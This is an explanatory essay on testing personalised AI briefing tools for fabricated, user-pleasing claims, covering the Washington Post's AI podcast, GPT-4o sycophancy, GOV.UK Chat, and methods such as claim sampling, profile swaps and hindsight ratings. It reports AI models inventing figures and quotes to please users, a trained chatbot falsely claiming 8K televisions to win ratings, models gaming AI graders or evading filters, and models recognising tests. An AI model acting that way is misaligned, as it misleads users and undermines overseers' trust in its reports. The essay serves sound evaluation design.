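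These figures are invented, and no study seems to have measured this effect in a pilot of a personalised AI product. The nearest evidence is the "acquisition bias" that Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) describe in *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews*. Mostly people who already view a product favourably buy it, so they are the ones who can review it. Missing critics from the start has a similar effect on the average to losing them later, but the process is different.

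In the example, only 289 of the original 500 readers remain after eight weeks, which would worry any manager who tracked how many people came back. But return rates don't distinguish a reader who left because she had caught an invented figure from one who left because she was busy.

Users who stay with a product may become attached to it and resist changes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where that model had been the default for more than a year. Many users protested that they had lost something warmer or more familiar, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

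OpenAI had already withdrawn the very flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o when users asked for the model back. Their complaints were mostly about tone and personality, so they were not demanding false information. Still, the case shows that a fairly small group can delay a change by several months. If a briefing company replaced its invented figures with "no results published yet", some of its most loyal readers might object in the same way, and the company would have to explain why the new version was better.

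### The Washington Post's personalised podcast

In all these mechanisms, checking the facts early could limit the damage. At the Washington Post, this happened before the public heard anything.

The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the app selected about four stories based on the listener's reading and listening history and the topics they followed, and two synthetic hosts discussed each story for less than two minutes. Listeners could also choose the topics, the voices and the length.

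*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create personalized podcasts* (Chappell, 2025) reports that one language model turned each of the Post's own articles into a short script, and a second model checked the script for accuracy. The tool had a much easier task than the river briefing because a correct account of every story already existed.

Even so, the scripts did badly in testing. For *‘Iterate through’*, Tani (2025) obtained a summary of the internal tests, in which testers marked each script as publishable or not. In three rounds, between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts failed. According to the internal review, more small changes to the model's instructions were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk".

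The testers had instructions to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, because the purpose was to produce the fullest possible list of problems. A script could presumably fail for its tone or a badly phrased attribution, so a failure rate above two-thirds doesn't mean that as many scripts contained false statements. Even if half of the failures had been mere doubts, between 34 and 42 per cent of scripts would still have been unfit to publish by the paper's own standard.

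The product review team recommended going ahead. It said it would "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom, and that a label would warn listeners that the tool was a work in progress and could make mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion that small changes wouldn't help, unless the team had larger changes in mind.

Less than 48 hours after the Washington Post released its AI-generated podcasts, staff had found errors in them. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, cites four people who described mispronunciations, invented or misattributed quotes, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". One editor wrote that a serious newspaper would withdraw the tool immediately.

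Some people on the product side regarded the errors as a normal part of testing. Shortly before the launch, Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, had told Morrissey in *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy* that for technology people "getting something slightly wrong is not the end of the world", whereas the media often treat it as if it were. He added that he could see both sides.

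Khosla had earlier favoured letting a chatbot admit it had no answer. In Nieman Lab's *Why “Sorry, I don’t know” is sometimes the best answer* (2024), he discussed the Post's first AI chatbot, which answered questions about climate change from the paper's own reporting. He said Google might regard "I don't know" as a failure, but for the Post it was a success. A podcast that promises four stories doesn't have that option, because it has to fill the time.

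Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, told Digiday that her team would look at return and engagement rates, and at listening habits more than audience size. A spokesperson told Tani that new products go through a beta stage and that the paper launches them "only if they prove to be successful for the customer." The team had also built an internal quality score that covered factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging the podcast was. The Post therefore measured accuracy, but it emphasised customers when it publicly described what would decide the podcast's future.

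That emphasis matters because listeners could not easily find the errors. The staff who noticed an invented quote knew the articles, and in some cases may have written them. An ordinary listener would have to stop the podcast, open the article and search for the quote. A note in the app advised people to "verify information" against the source material. But users of Search Arena, a public website for comparing search assistants, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, so it seems unlikely that many listeners would follow this advice.

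Correcting a personalised podcast is also harder than correcting an article. Anyone who opens a corrected article sees the correction, but to correct a podcast, the Post would have to know which listeners had heard the faulty episode and reach them again. The paper's newsroom union noted that the Post normally issues corrections for errors in its stories, and asked why the union should support technology "held to a different, lower standard".

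None of the reports shows that the errors suited the listeners. Personalisation affected which stories people heard and how the hosts presented them, and the reported errors read like ordinary fabrications and misattributions. Kattleman's description of the process suggests that everyone who received a story heard much the same script. If so, an invented quote could not have been tailored to any one listener. The Post could test this by comparing scripts of the same article for listeners with different interests. The case is good evidence that a company can overrule a fact-check, but it doesn't tell us whether fabrications are tailored to users.

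The public had not yet used the podcast when the paper decided to release it, so this case isn't evidence that praise overruled the check either. The decision rested on the expectation that people would like the podcast. That expectation had some basis, since a senior product manager at a rival news organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalisation in research. But Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, told him that people worry personalised news will leave them out of the loop.

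Within a week of launching its AI podcasts, the Post confirmed that it would continue them, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an interview with Khosla published in May, describes the paper as still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts. In June, McQuarrie's *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (2026) reported that the product was available to registered users of the app. The Post does not appear to have published a later failure rate, so it is impossible to tell whether the scripts became more accurate or listeners kept using them unchanged.

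Meanwhile, the paper had cut more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff. Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs* reports that the audio department was "all but eliminated" and the paper's main human-made podcast, which had reached almost half a million people a month, was cancelled. Nothing suggests that the AI podcast caused the cuts, but they mean that fewer people at the paper now know its stories well enough to notice an invented quote.

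### Pilots that measured satisfaction and accuracy separately

Other organisations have measured user satisfaction and accuracy separately. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using pages from the British government's website. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a pilot with about 1,000 invited users. Nearly 70 per cent found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. The team also checked the answers and found that they were not accurate enough for a government website, with a few cases of fabrication.

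Some users underestimated the risk of error because they trusted anything that carried the GOV.UK name. If the team had asked only about satisfaction, it would have had a fairly good result and no sign of this problem.

The accuracy findings seem to have affected the decision. In November 2024 the government announced another limited trial, for up to 15,000 business users, rather than opening the tool to everyone. Satisfaction of 65 per cent might have been a reason for more work anyway, so accuracy may not have been decisive. But the team treated accuracy as a condition for wider release, whereas the Post released its podcast hoping to fix the errors later. A government department also has less to gain from being first and more to lose if someone acts on wrong tax advice.

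Tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the record are a more favourable case, because the doctor using them knows what the record should say. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) describes their introduction at a large Californian medical group, where 3,442 doctors used one in about 300,000 consultations over ten weeks. The group asked doctors and patients for their opinions, and also scored a sample of 35 notes for quality, which averaged 48 points out of 50.

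The reviewers still found invented details. In one consultation, the doctor talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the note recorded that the examination had taken place. The doctor had been in the room and was supposed to check the draft before it entered the patient's record, so they had a good chance of catching such an error if they read the draft carefully, though a busy doctor may well not.

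Because the quality scores and the users' opinions agreed, the group never had to choose between them, and it went on using the tools. With only 35 notes, it could also have missed a serious error that occurred in one note in a hundred, since a random sample of that size has about a 70 per cent chance (0.99^35) of containing no such note.

These examples suggest that organisations can check accuracy during a pilot, even if they aren't AI companies. They don't show how often companies do this, because an organisation that measures accuracy and gets a respectable result is more likely to publish than one that never measured it.

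### Can public complaints undo a bad release?

OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within three days of finishing the release, which is the strongest reason to doubt that early errors become permanent. Software is easier to replace than a printed book, and a company that has saved the old version can restore it within a day.

The withdrawal depended on a fault that people could see for themselves. Users shared many screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd ideas, and anyone who read one could tell that something was wrong. The Post's listeners could not recognise an invented quote so easily. Most complaints came from the paper's own staff, and the Post kept the podcast. The comparison is imperfect because the Post had labelled its product as a test, while OpenAI had changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people, so the two companies faced very different pressure.

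Public complaints can also discourage or encourage models that please users. In April 2025 they helped to remove a model that flattered people too much, and in August they helped to bring back one that many users found warmer than its replacement. Neither campaign was about the model's factual accuracy. The version that OpenAI restored in April was itself sycophantic, which suggests that much of the sycophancy remained after the complaints had removed the worst of it.

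Both companies had warnings before release but gave them less weight than users' approval, which OpenAI had measured and the Post only expected. These two cases don't show that companies usually ignore such warnings, because journalists have little reason to report on a pilot that a company quietly stopped after a bad fact-check. A bad release that nobody noticed would also go unreported. For example, an invented pollution figure in the river reader's briefing reaches only her, and because she is pleased with it, she has no reason to post a screenshot.

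## Which checks would expose the problem during a pilot?

The river reader is happy with the invented figure she received and won't report it, so the company has to look for such errors itself. It can compare claims with their sources, ask the same question on behalf of readers with opposite priorities, and show items to people who didn't request them. It can also go back to readers once the facts are known and work out how much of the praise went to false items. Each check misses some errors that another would catch.

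### Checking a sample of claims against their sources

The company first splits its briefings into separate factual claims. The river item contains at least two, that a volunteer project works on the river and that it has cut pollution by 40 per cent in a year. The company then draws claims at random from everything it sent out, and a checker looks for a source for each one. The checker should record "false" and "no source found" separately. Nobody has measured the pollution, so nobody can show that the 40 per cent figure is wrong, and a checker who could only choose between true and false might let it through.

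If a share p of all claims is false, the chance that n random claims include at least one false one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Comparing two versions takes many more claims. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of claims per version is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table assumes that each claim takes ten minutes to check.

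| Aim | Claims to check | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding a false claim if 5% are false | 59 | 10 hours |
| 95% chance of finding a false claim if 1% are false | 299 | 50 hours |
| Telling an error rate of 5% from one of 8% | about 1,055 per version | 350 hours |

Neither formula includes the number of readers, so a sample of 299 claims is as informative for a product with a million readers as for one with 500. Even if all 59 claims are correct, the true error rate could still be almost 5 per cent. Claims from the same briefing tend to be right or wrong together because one bad source can affect several of them. It is therefore better to check one claim from each of 59 briefings than 20 claims from each of three.

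A random sample can easily miss errors that affect only a few readers. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model misbehaved only with the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for doing so. Suppose 2 per cent of readers get briefings in which half the claims are invented good news. Then only 1 per cent of all claims are false, and a random sample of 59 claims has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them. The company can reduce this risk by grouping readers with similar profiles and sampling from each group.

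Checking a sample of claims won't reveal what a briefing leaves out, and it won't show whether the errors suit the readers unless the checker marks each false claim as welcome or unwelcome to the person who received it. If 21 out of 30 false claims were welcome, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. But at an error rate of 5 per cent, the company would have to check about 600 claims to find 30 false ones. Even then, the split might arise only because news about volunteer projects is usually cheerful.

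### Can software do the checking?

A language model with web search can check thousands of claims for less than it costs to pay people to check a few hundred. OpenAI measures its own models this way. An AI grader with web access judged answers from GPT-5.2, the model introduced in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports that the grader found errors in 0.8 per cent of claims and at least one major error in 5.8 per cent of responses.

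The two figures show how much the unit of measurement matters. If 0.8 per cent of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 15 per cent of briefings with 20 claims each would contain at least one error. Both figures also come from the grader's verdicts, so they include any mistakes the grader made.

Those mistakes can distort the results a good deal. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. If 50 out of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 40 of those and about 48 true ones, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. The company would see an error rate of 8.75 per cent instead of 5. It can correct for this if it knows how good the checker is:

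true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05. To find the catch rate and the false alarm rate, people have to check some of the same claims by hand, including some the software passed.

They need to do this for each version, because one version's errors may be harder to catch. Suppose 5 per cent of claims are false in both versions, but the checker catches 90 per cent of version A's errors and only 50 per cent of version B's, which sound more plausible. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true claims in each version, it flags 9.25 per cent of A's claims and 7.25 per cent of B's. The company would wrongly conclude that B was more accurate.

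Choosing between versions by the checker's score makes this worse, because the winner may be the version whose errors the checker misses. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, training produced a model that got around a filter in much the same way. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the model very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it is a reason to keep some human checking.

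The Washington Post's podcast is also a warning, because staff found invented quotes in scripts that a second model had checked. The river item would be harder to check than those scripts. A search would find the project's real website, which describes the volunteers' work, and a lax checker might accept that as support for the figure.

### Swapping the profile

The company can test whether facts change to suit the reader by rerunning real requests from the pilot with only the profile changed. For example, it can ask how much the project has cut pollution, first with the profile of someone who loves clean rivers and then with the profile of someone who thinks volunteer clean-ups waste public money. If one answer is "40 per cent" and the other is "no measurable effect", the company knows without checking any sources that at least one is wrong.

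Answers also vary between runs even when the profile stays the same, so the company should ask each question several times with the same profile for comparison. Suppose that, of 200 questions, 12 get the cheerful answer only for the sympathetic reader, two get it only for the sceptical reader, and the rest get the same answer for both. If the profile made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3 per cent of the time. This method requires much less testing than comparing error rates between two versions, because each question serves as its own control.

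The test misses any error that appears under every profile. If the tool also reports the 40 per cent cut to the sceptic, the figure passes, even though it is false and pleases the river reader. So the company needs the source check to count the errors, and the profile swap to find out whether they depend on the reader's profile.

Some differences are harmless. The tool might tell one reader how many hours volunteers worked and the other what the project cost, and both could be true. The person or program comparing the answers has to match up the facts, ignore differences in wording and emphasis, and look up any facts that conflict.

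A made-up profile of one or two sentences may also affect a model differently from months of real conversation. Some pilot users might let the company run the test with their real histories. A company that runs its own model could try to suppress the profile's influence inside the model, but the swap test uses only the answers, so it also works on a rented model. Asking 200 questions three times with each of two profiles produces 1,200 short answers. A small team could generate them in an afternoon and compare them in a day or two.

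### Ratings from people who did not ask

The company can also show the same items to strangers and give only some of them the sources. Suppose 85 per cent of the original readers approve of items with unsupported figures, compared with 75 per cent of strangers who don't see the sources and 20 per cent of strangers who do. The 10-point gap between the original readers and the strangers without sources would suggest that readers are more lenient towards content made for them. The 55-point gap between the two groups of strangers would come from seeing the sources. In that case, the company would gain little from hiring independent raters unless it also gave them the sources.

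In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who had not written the questions often approved of wrong answers that came with convincing evidence, which gives some reason to expect a pattern like this. The comparison would also test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled rating, which has not yet been tested.

Strangers can share a bias of their own, which more ratings won't remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out a further problem: when raters' errors are correlated, each extra rater adds less information. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth only

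n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine.

The paper applies this to tired or distressed annotators, offering a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Most public evidence on strain among such workers concerns people who label harmful content, not people who compare helpful answers. But the statistical point applies more widely. If the briefing company recruits its strangers from an environmental charity's mailing list, they will probably hope for the same good news as the river reader. Recruiting a few sceptics would help more than another fifty supporters would.

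Strangers may also miss errors that a reader with local knowledge would notice. To judge whether an item suits its reader, they have to see some of her profile, so the company must ask for her consent or remove anything that identifies her. If two strangers each spend five minutes on each of 100 items, the ratings take about 17 hours in total.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

An early rating partly reflects what the user expects to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a chatbot two ways to earn a better rating: it can help the user make a better decision, or it can make her more optimistic about the decision she has made. They describe the difference with two values:

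- The foresight value is how well the user's decision would turn out, on average, if the world were as she believes it to be after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is how well the same decision would turn out, on average, in a world predicted by a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by misleading the user, but not the hindsight value, because its words don't affect the predicted world. The separate model may be wrong about the world, but its errors don't reward the chatbot for misleading the user.

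Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, asked a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see, then bought one or left. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and leaving scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

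A large Llama model played the customers, and smaller Llama models were trained on its preferences between conversations. Some learned from preferences stated right after the conversation, others from preferences stated after the simulated customer had seen the outcome. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual results got steadily worse. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

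The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
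|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same first ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, first ratings had no significant correlation with how good the decision was (p = 0.47). The correlation was significant for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), so first ratings were more informative when the chatbot was more truthful.

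With averages and spreads like these, a pilot would need about 25 people per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in second ratings. Detecting the difference in first ratings would take more than 6,000 people per version, and that difference would favour the wrong chatbot.

The experiment probably makes the method look better than it would in an ordinary pilot. The researchers gave participants one clear requirement, and participants learned for certain whether the product met it. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, and with only ten scenarios, a few unusual ones could have influenced the averages. A language model produced the ratings used for training, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a company trained on real customers' second ratings.

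Some evidence suggests that the benefit of training with hindsight extends beyond shopping. On a test of factual question answering, the original Llama model scored 0.41, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.38, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.52. The additional training for both versions used only shop conversations. Differences on a sycophancy test were much smaller.

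The river reader buys nothing, so she won't learn the truth about the project unless someone tells her. A simulated outcome wouldn't help, because there is no list of facts about local river projects to base it on. The company would have to check the item, write to her a few weeks later to say that the project has published no results, and ask her to rate the item again. As with Tintarev and Masthoff's before-and-after ratings, the difference between her two ratings would show how much of her approval depended on not knowing this.

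A lower second rating may partly reflect disappointment with the news itself. To allow for this, the company should also send follow-ups about accurate items, including some whose stories later took a bad turn. People who ignore the follow-up may be less interested or less forgiving than those who reply, so the replies may not be representative. The follow-up also delays the result by several weeks and requires the company to tell its first customers that it sent them something false, which it arguably should do anyway.

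### Which items earned the praise?

Once someone has checked a sample of items, the company can compare the results with the ratings those items received. In the A/B test described earlier, readers marked 70 per cent of version A's items "excellent" and 78 per cent of version B's. Suppose the company checks 500 items from each version and finds the following.

| Version | Figures in the item | Items | Marked "excellent" | Share |
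|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported | 475 | 331 | 70% |
| A | Unsupported | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| B | Supported | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| B | Unsupported | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Readers liked the supported items equally well in both versions, so B's whole lead comes from its unsupported figures. A gave readers 331 items that were both supported and rated "excellent", compared with 210 from B. A manager would have a reason to release B only if they saw the overall ratings without this table.

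The comparison takes almost no work beyond the checking, as long as the company has recorded which reader received each item and how she rated it. The sample has to come from all the items sent, including those that nobody rated. If ratings are as rare as the heart reactions in Meta's chatbot, a random sample would contain hardly any rated items, so the company would have to draw an extra sample of rated items and analyse it separately.

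Unsupported items may get high ratings because they cover more popular subjects, rather than because readers like the invented figures. Comparing how both versions covered the same stories would remove most of this doubt. The table also leaves out errors that the checkers missed, so a poor automated checker would make version B look better here too.

### A limit that approval cannot override

These results won't help if the company can dismiss them afterwards. The Post's testers had failed most of the podcast scripts, and the product team recommended the release anyway. A company can make results harder to dismiss by deciding before the pilot what error rate it will accept, and by letting someone outside the product team stop the release. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* similarly sets out in advance how large an effect would count as evidence for its hypothesis.

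Suppose the briefing company will release the tool only if it is 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of claims are false or unsupported. If it checks 300 claims, it can accept at most one bad claim. This rule is strict enough that a tool with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would fail about 44 per cent of the time. To let more good tools through, the company could check more claims or accept a looser limit. Either decision is easier to make honestly before anyone has seen the readers' ratings.

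The limit should apply to false claims, not to the number of correct ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on a test of how many facts it could recall, but 15th on a related measure that penalises models for answering wrongly when they could have admitted ignorance. A limit based on correct answers would have favoured the model for guessing. In a briefing, a wrong guess would be an invented figure where the model could have written "no results published yet".

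A tool could also meet the limit by saying very little or by being needlessly gloomy, so the company should check for those faults too. Anthropic did this for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5. It reported that sycophancy and hallucination had improved markedly, but that "wet blanket" replies, its term for excessively discouraging ones, had increased.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement, which changes what a model learns. A release limit works even for companies that don't train models, and it doesn't require anyone to explain why an error occurred.

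### What do AI developers test?

Leading developers test their models for false content and flattery, but their published tests are poorly suited to a personalised briefing. A small company that rents its model may therefore not be able to rely on the developer to have done these checks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test of factual accuracy based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error. OpenAI gave the new model the same conversations and measured whether it made any factual error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor on both measures. This is a sensible use of feedback, because users who report an error have usually noticed something wrong. But the test would miss an invented figure that a reader liked, because nobody would have reported it. The card's sections on hallucination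 and alignment also have no headings for sycophancy, memory or user profiles.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same month, does report on sycophancy. One AI model played users and other roles in about 4,100 simulated investigations, and another scored the results on several dozen qualities. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models overall. But Anthropic defines sycophancy here as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and the river item contains none of these. If the tool had been given the project's website and had added a result that wasn't there, a separate score for misrepresenting files and other inputs would be more likely to catch the item.

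Anthropic tested factual accuracy with questions on 41 topics, which the model had to answer without a search tool. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more incorrect ones, because it declined fewer questions. The card has no heading for tests with memory or user profiles. The model playing the user could write the target model's instructions, so some of the simulated scenarios may have included a profile, but the published sycophancy score is an average over all the scenarios.

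Both companies have since released newer models and may have changed their methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cover the newer models.

Another weakness of simulated tests is that models increasingly recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's newest system card, notes that Mythos 5.2 scored high for this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Because a model may behave differently when it answers test questions, the briefing company has a reason to check items that readers actually received.

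### What did the state attorneys general ask for?

According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, to ask for stronger tests than these. They asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The letter cited deaths and other serious harm after conversations with chatbots, particularly among children and other vulnerable people.

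Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the requests in the attorneys general's letter for addressing "sycophantic and delusional outputs", including safety tests, staff training, named executives who take responsibility, product recall procedures, and independent audits. The news site Storyboard18 adds that the auditors could be academics or civil society groups and should be able to evaluate systems before release. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that the letter also asked companies to put safety ahead of profit.

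The company runs all the checks above on its own product and can ignore the results. An outside auditor would help with that weakness, but the letter's requests are not legally binding, and they focused on psychological harm. An auditor who looked only for flattery and delusion could approve a briefing tool that fabricates pollution figures in a neutral tone.

Two of the smaller requests would also need adapting. The attorneys general wanted a permanent warning on the screen where a person types, but the river reader types nothing and may read her briefing in an email. A recall would have to include sending a correction to everyone who had received the figure, a difficulty the Post's podcast also raised.

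### How much checking does a small pilot need?

The obvious objection to these checks is the time they take. Comparing two versions with error rates of 5 and 8 per cent would take one person about 350 hours, more than two months of work, and a company with five employees may not have that time to spare. Follow-up ratings add weeks of delay, during which a competitor may release its own tool. A company that expects to change its product every few days may also feel that any measurement will be out of date before it is finished.

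Careful testing also fails to prevent many of the faults people complain about. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 extensively, but most of the feedback Mowshowitz reviewed on its Astra model was negative. Users found it very intelligent but poor at understanding what they wanted. These reactions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI knew about at least part of the problem, since Sam Altman said when he announced the models that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with". Still, people can judge whether a tool understands them only by using it, so a pilot that only checked facts would reveal less about this problem.

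These are good reasons to limit the checks, but weaker reasons to skip them altogether. Most of the checks need not delay the pilot, because they can run while readers use the tool. Readers are also good at reporting faults that fact-checkers miss, such as dull or irrelevant items, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

How much the company checks should depend mainly on what people will do with the answers. For the river briefing, which people read for interest, it could check 60 claims, swap the profile on 50 questions and compare the results with readers' ratings. This would take two or three working days and would probably expose a tool that invents one figure in twenty, but probably miss one that invents one in a hundred. For a tool that summarises tax rules or medical records, an error rate of 1 per cent could do serious harm, so it would be reasonable to check at least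 299 claims and use outside raters and follow-up ratings, even in a small pilot.

The stakes can also rise after a pilot begins. If each weekly briefing contains 20 claims and 5 per cent are false, 500 pilot readers receive about 500 false claims a week and a million subscribers would receive about a million, but the sample needed to find the problem stays the same. If the company adds a "donate" button under the river item, readers will give money based on the 40 per cent figure, and a ten-hour check will no longer be enough.
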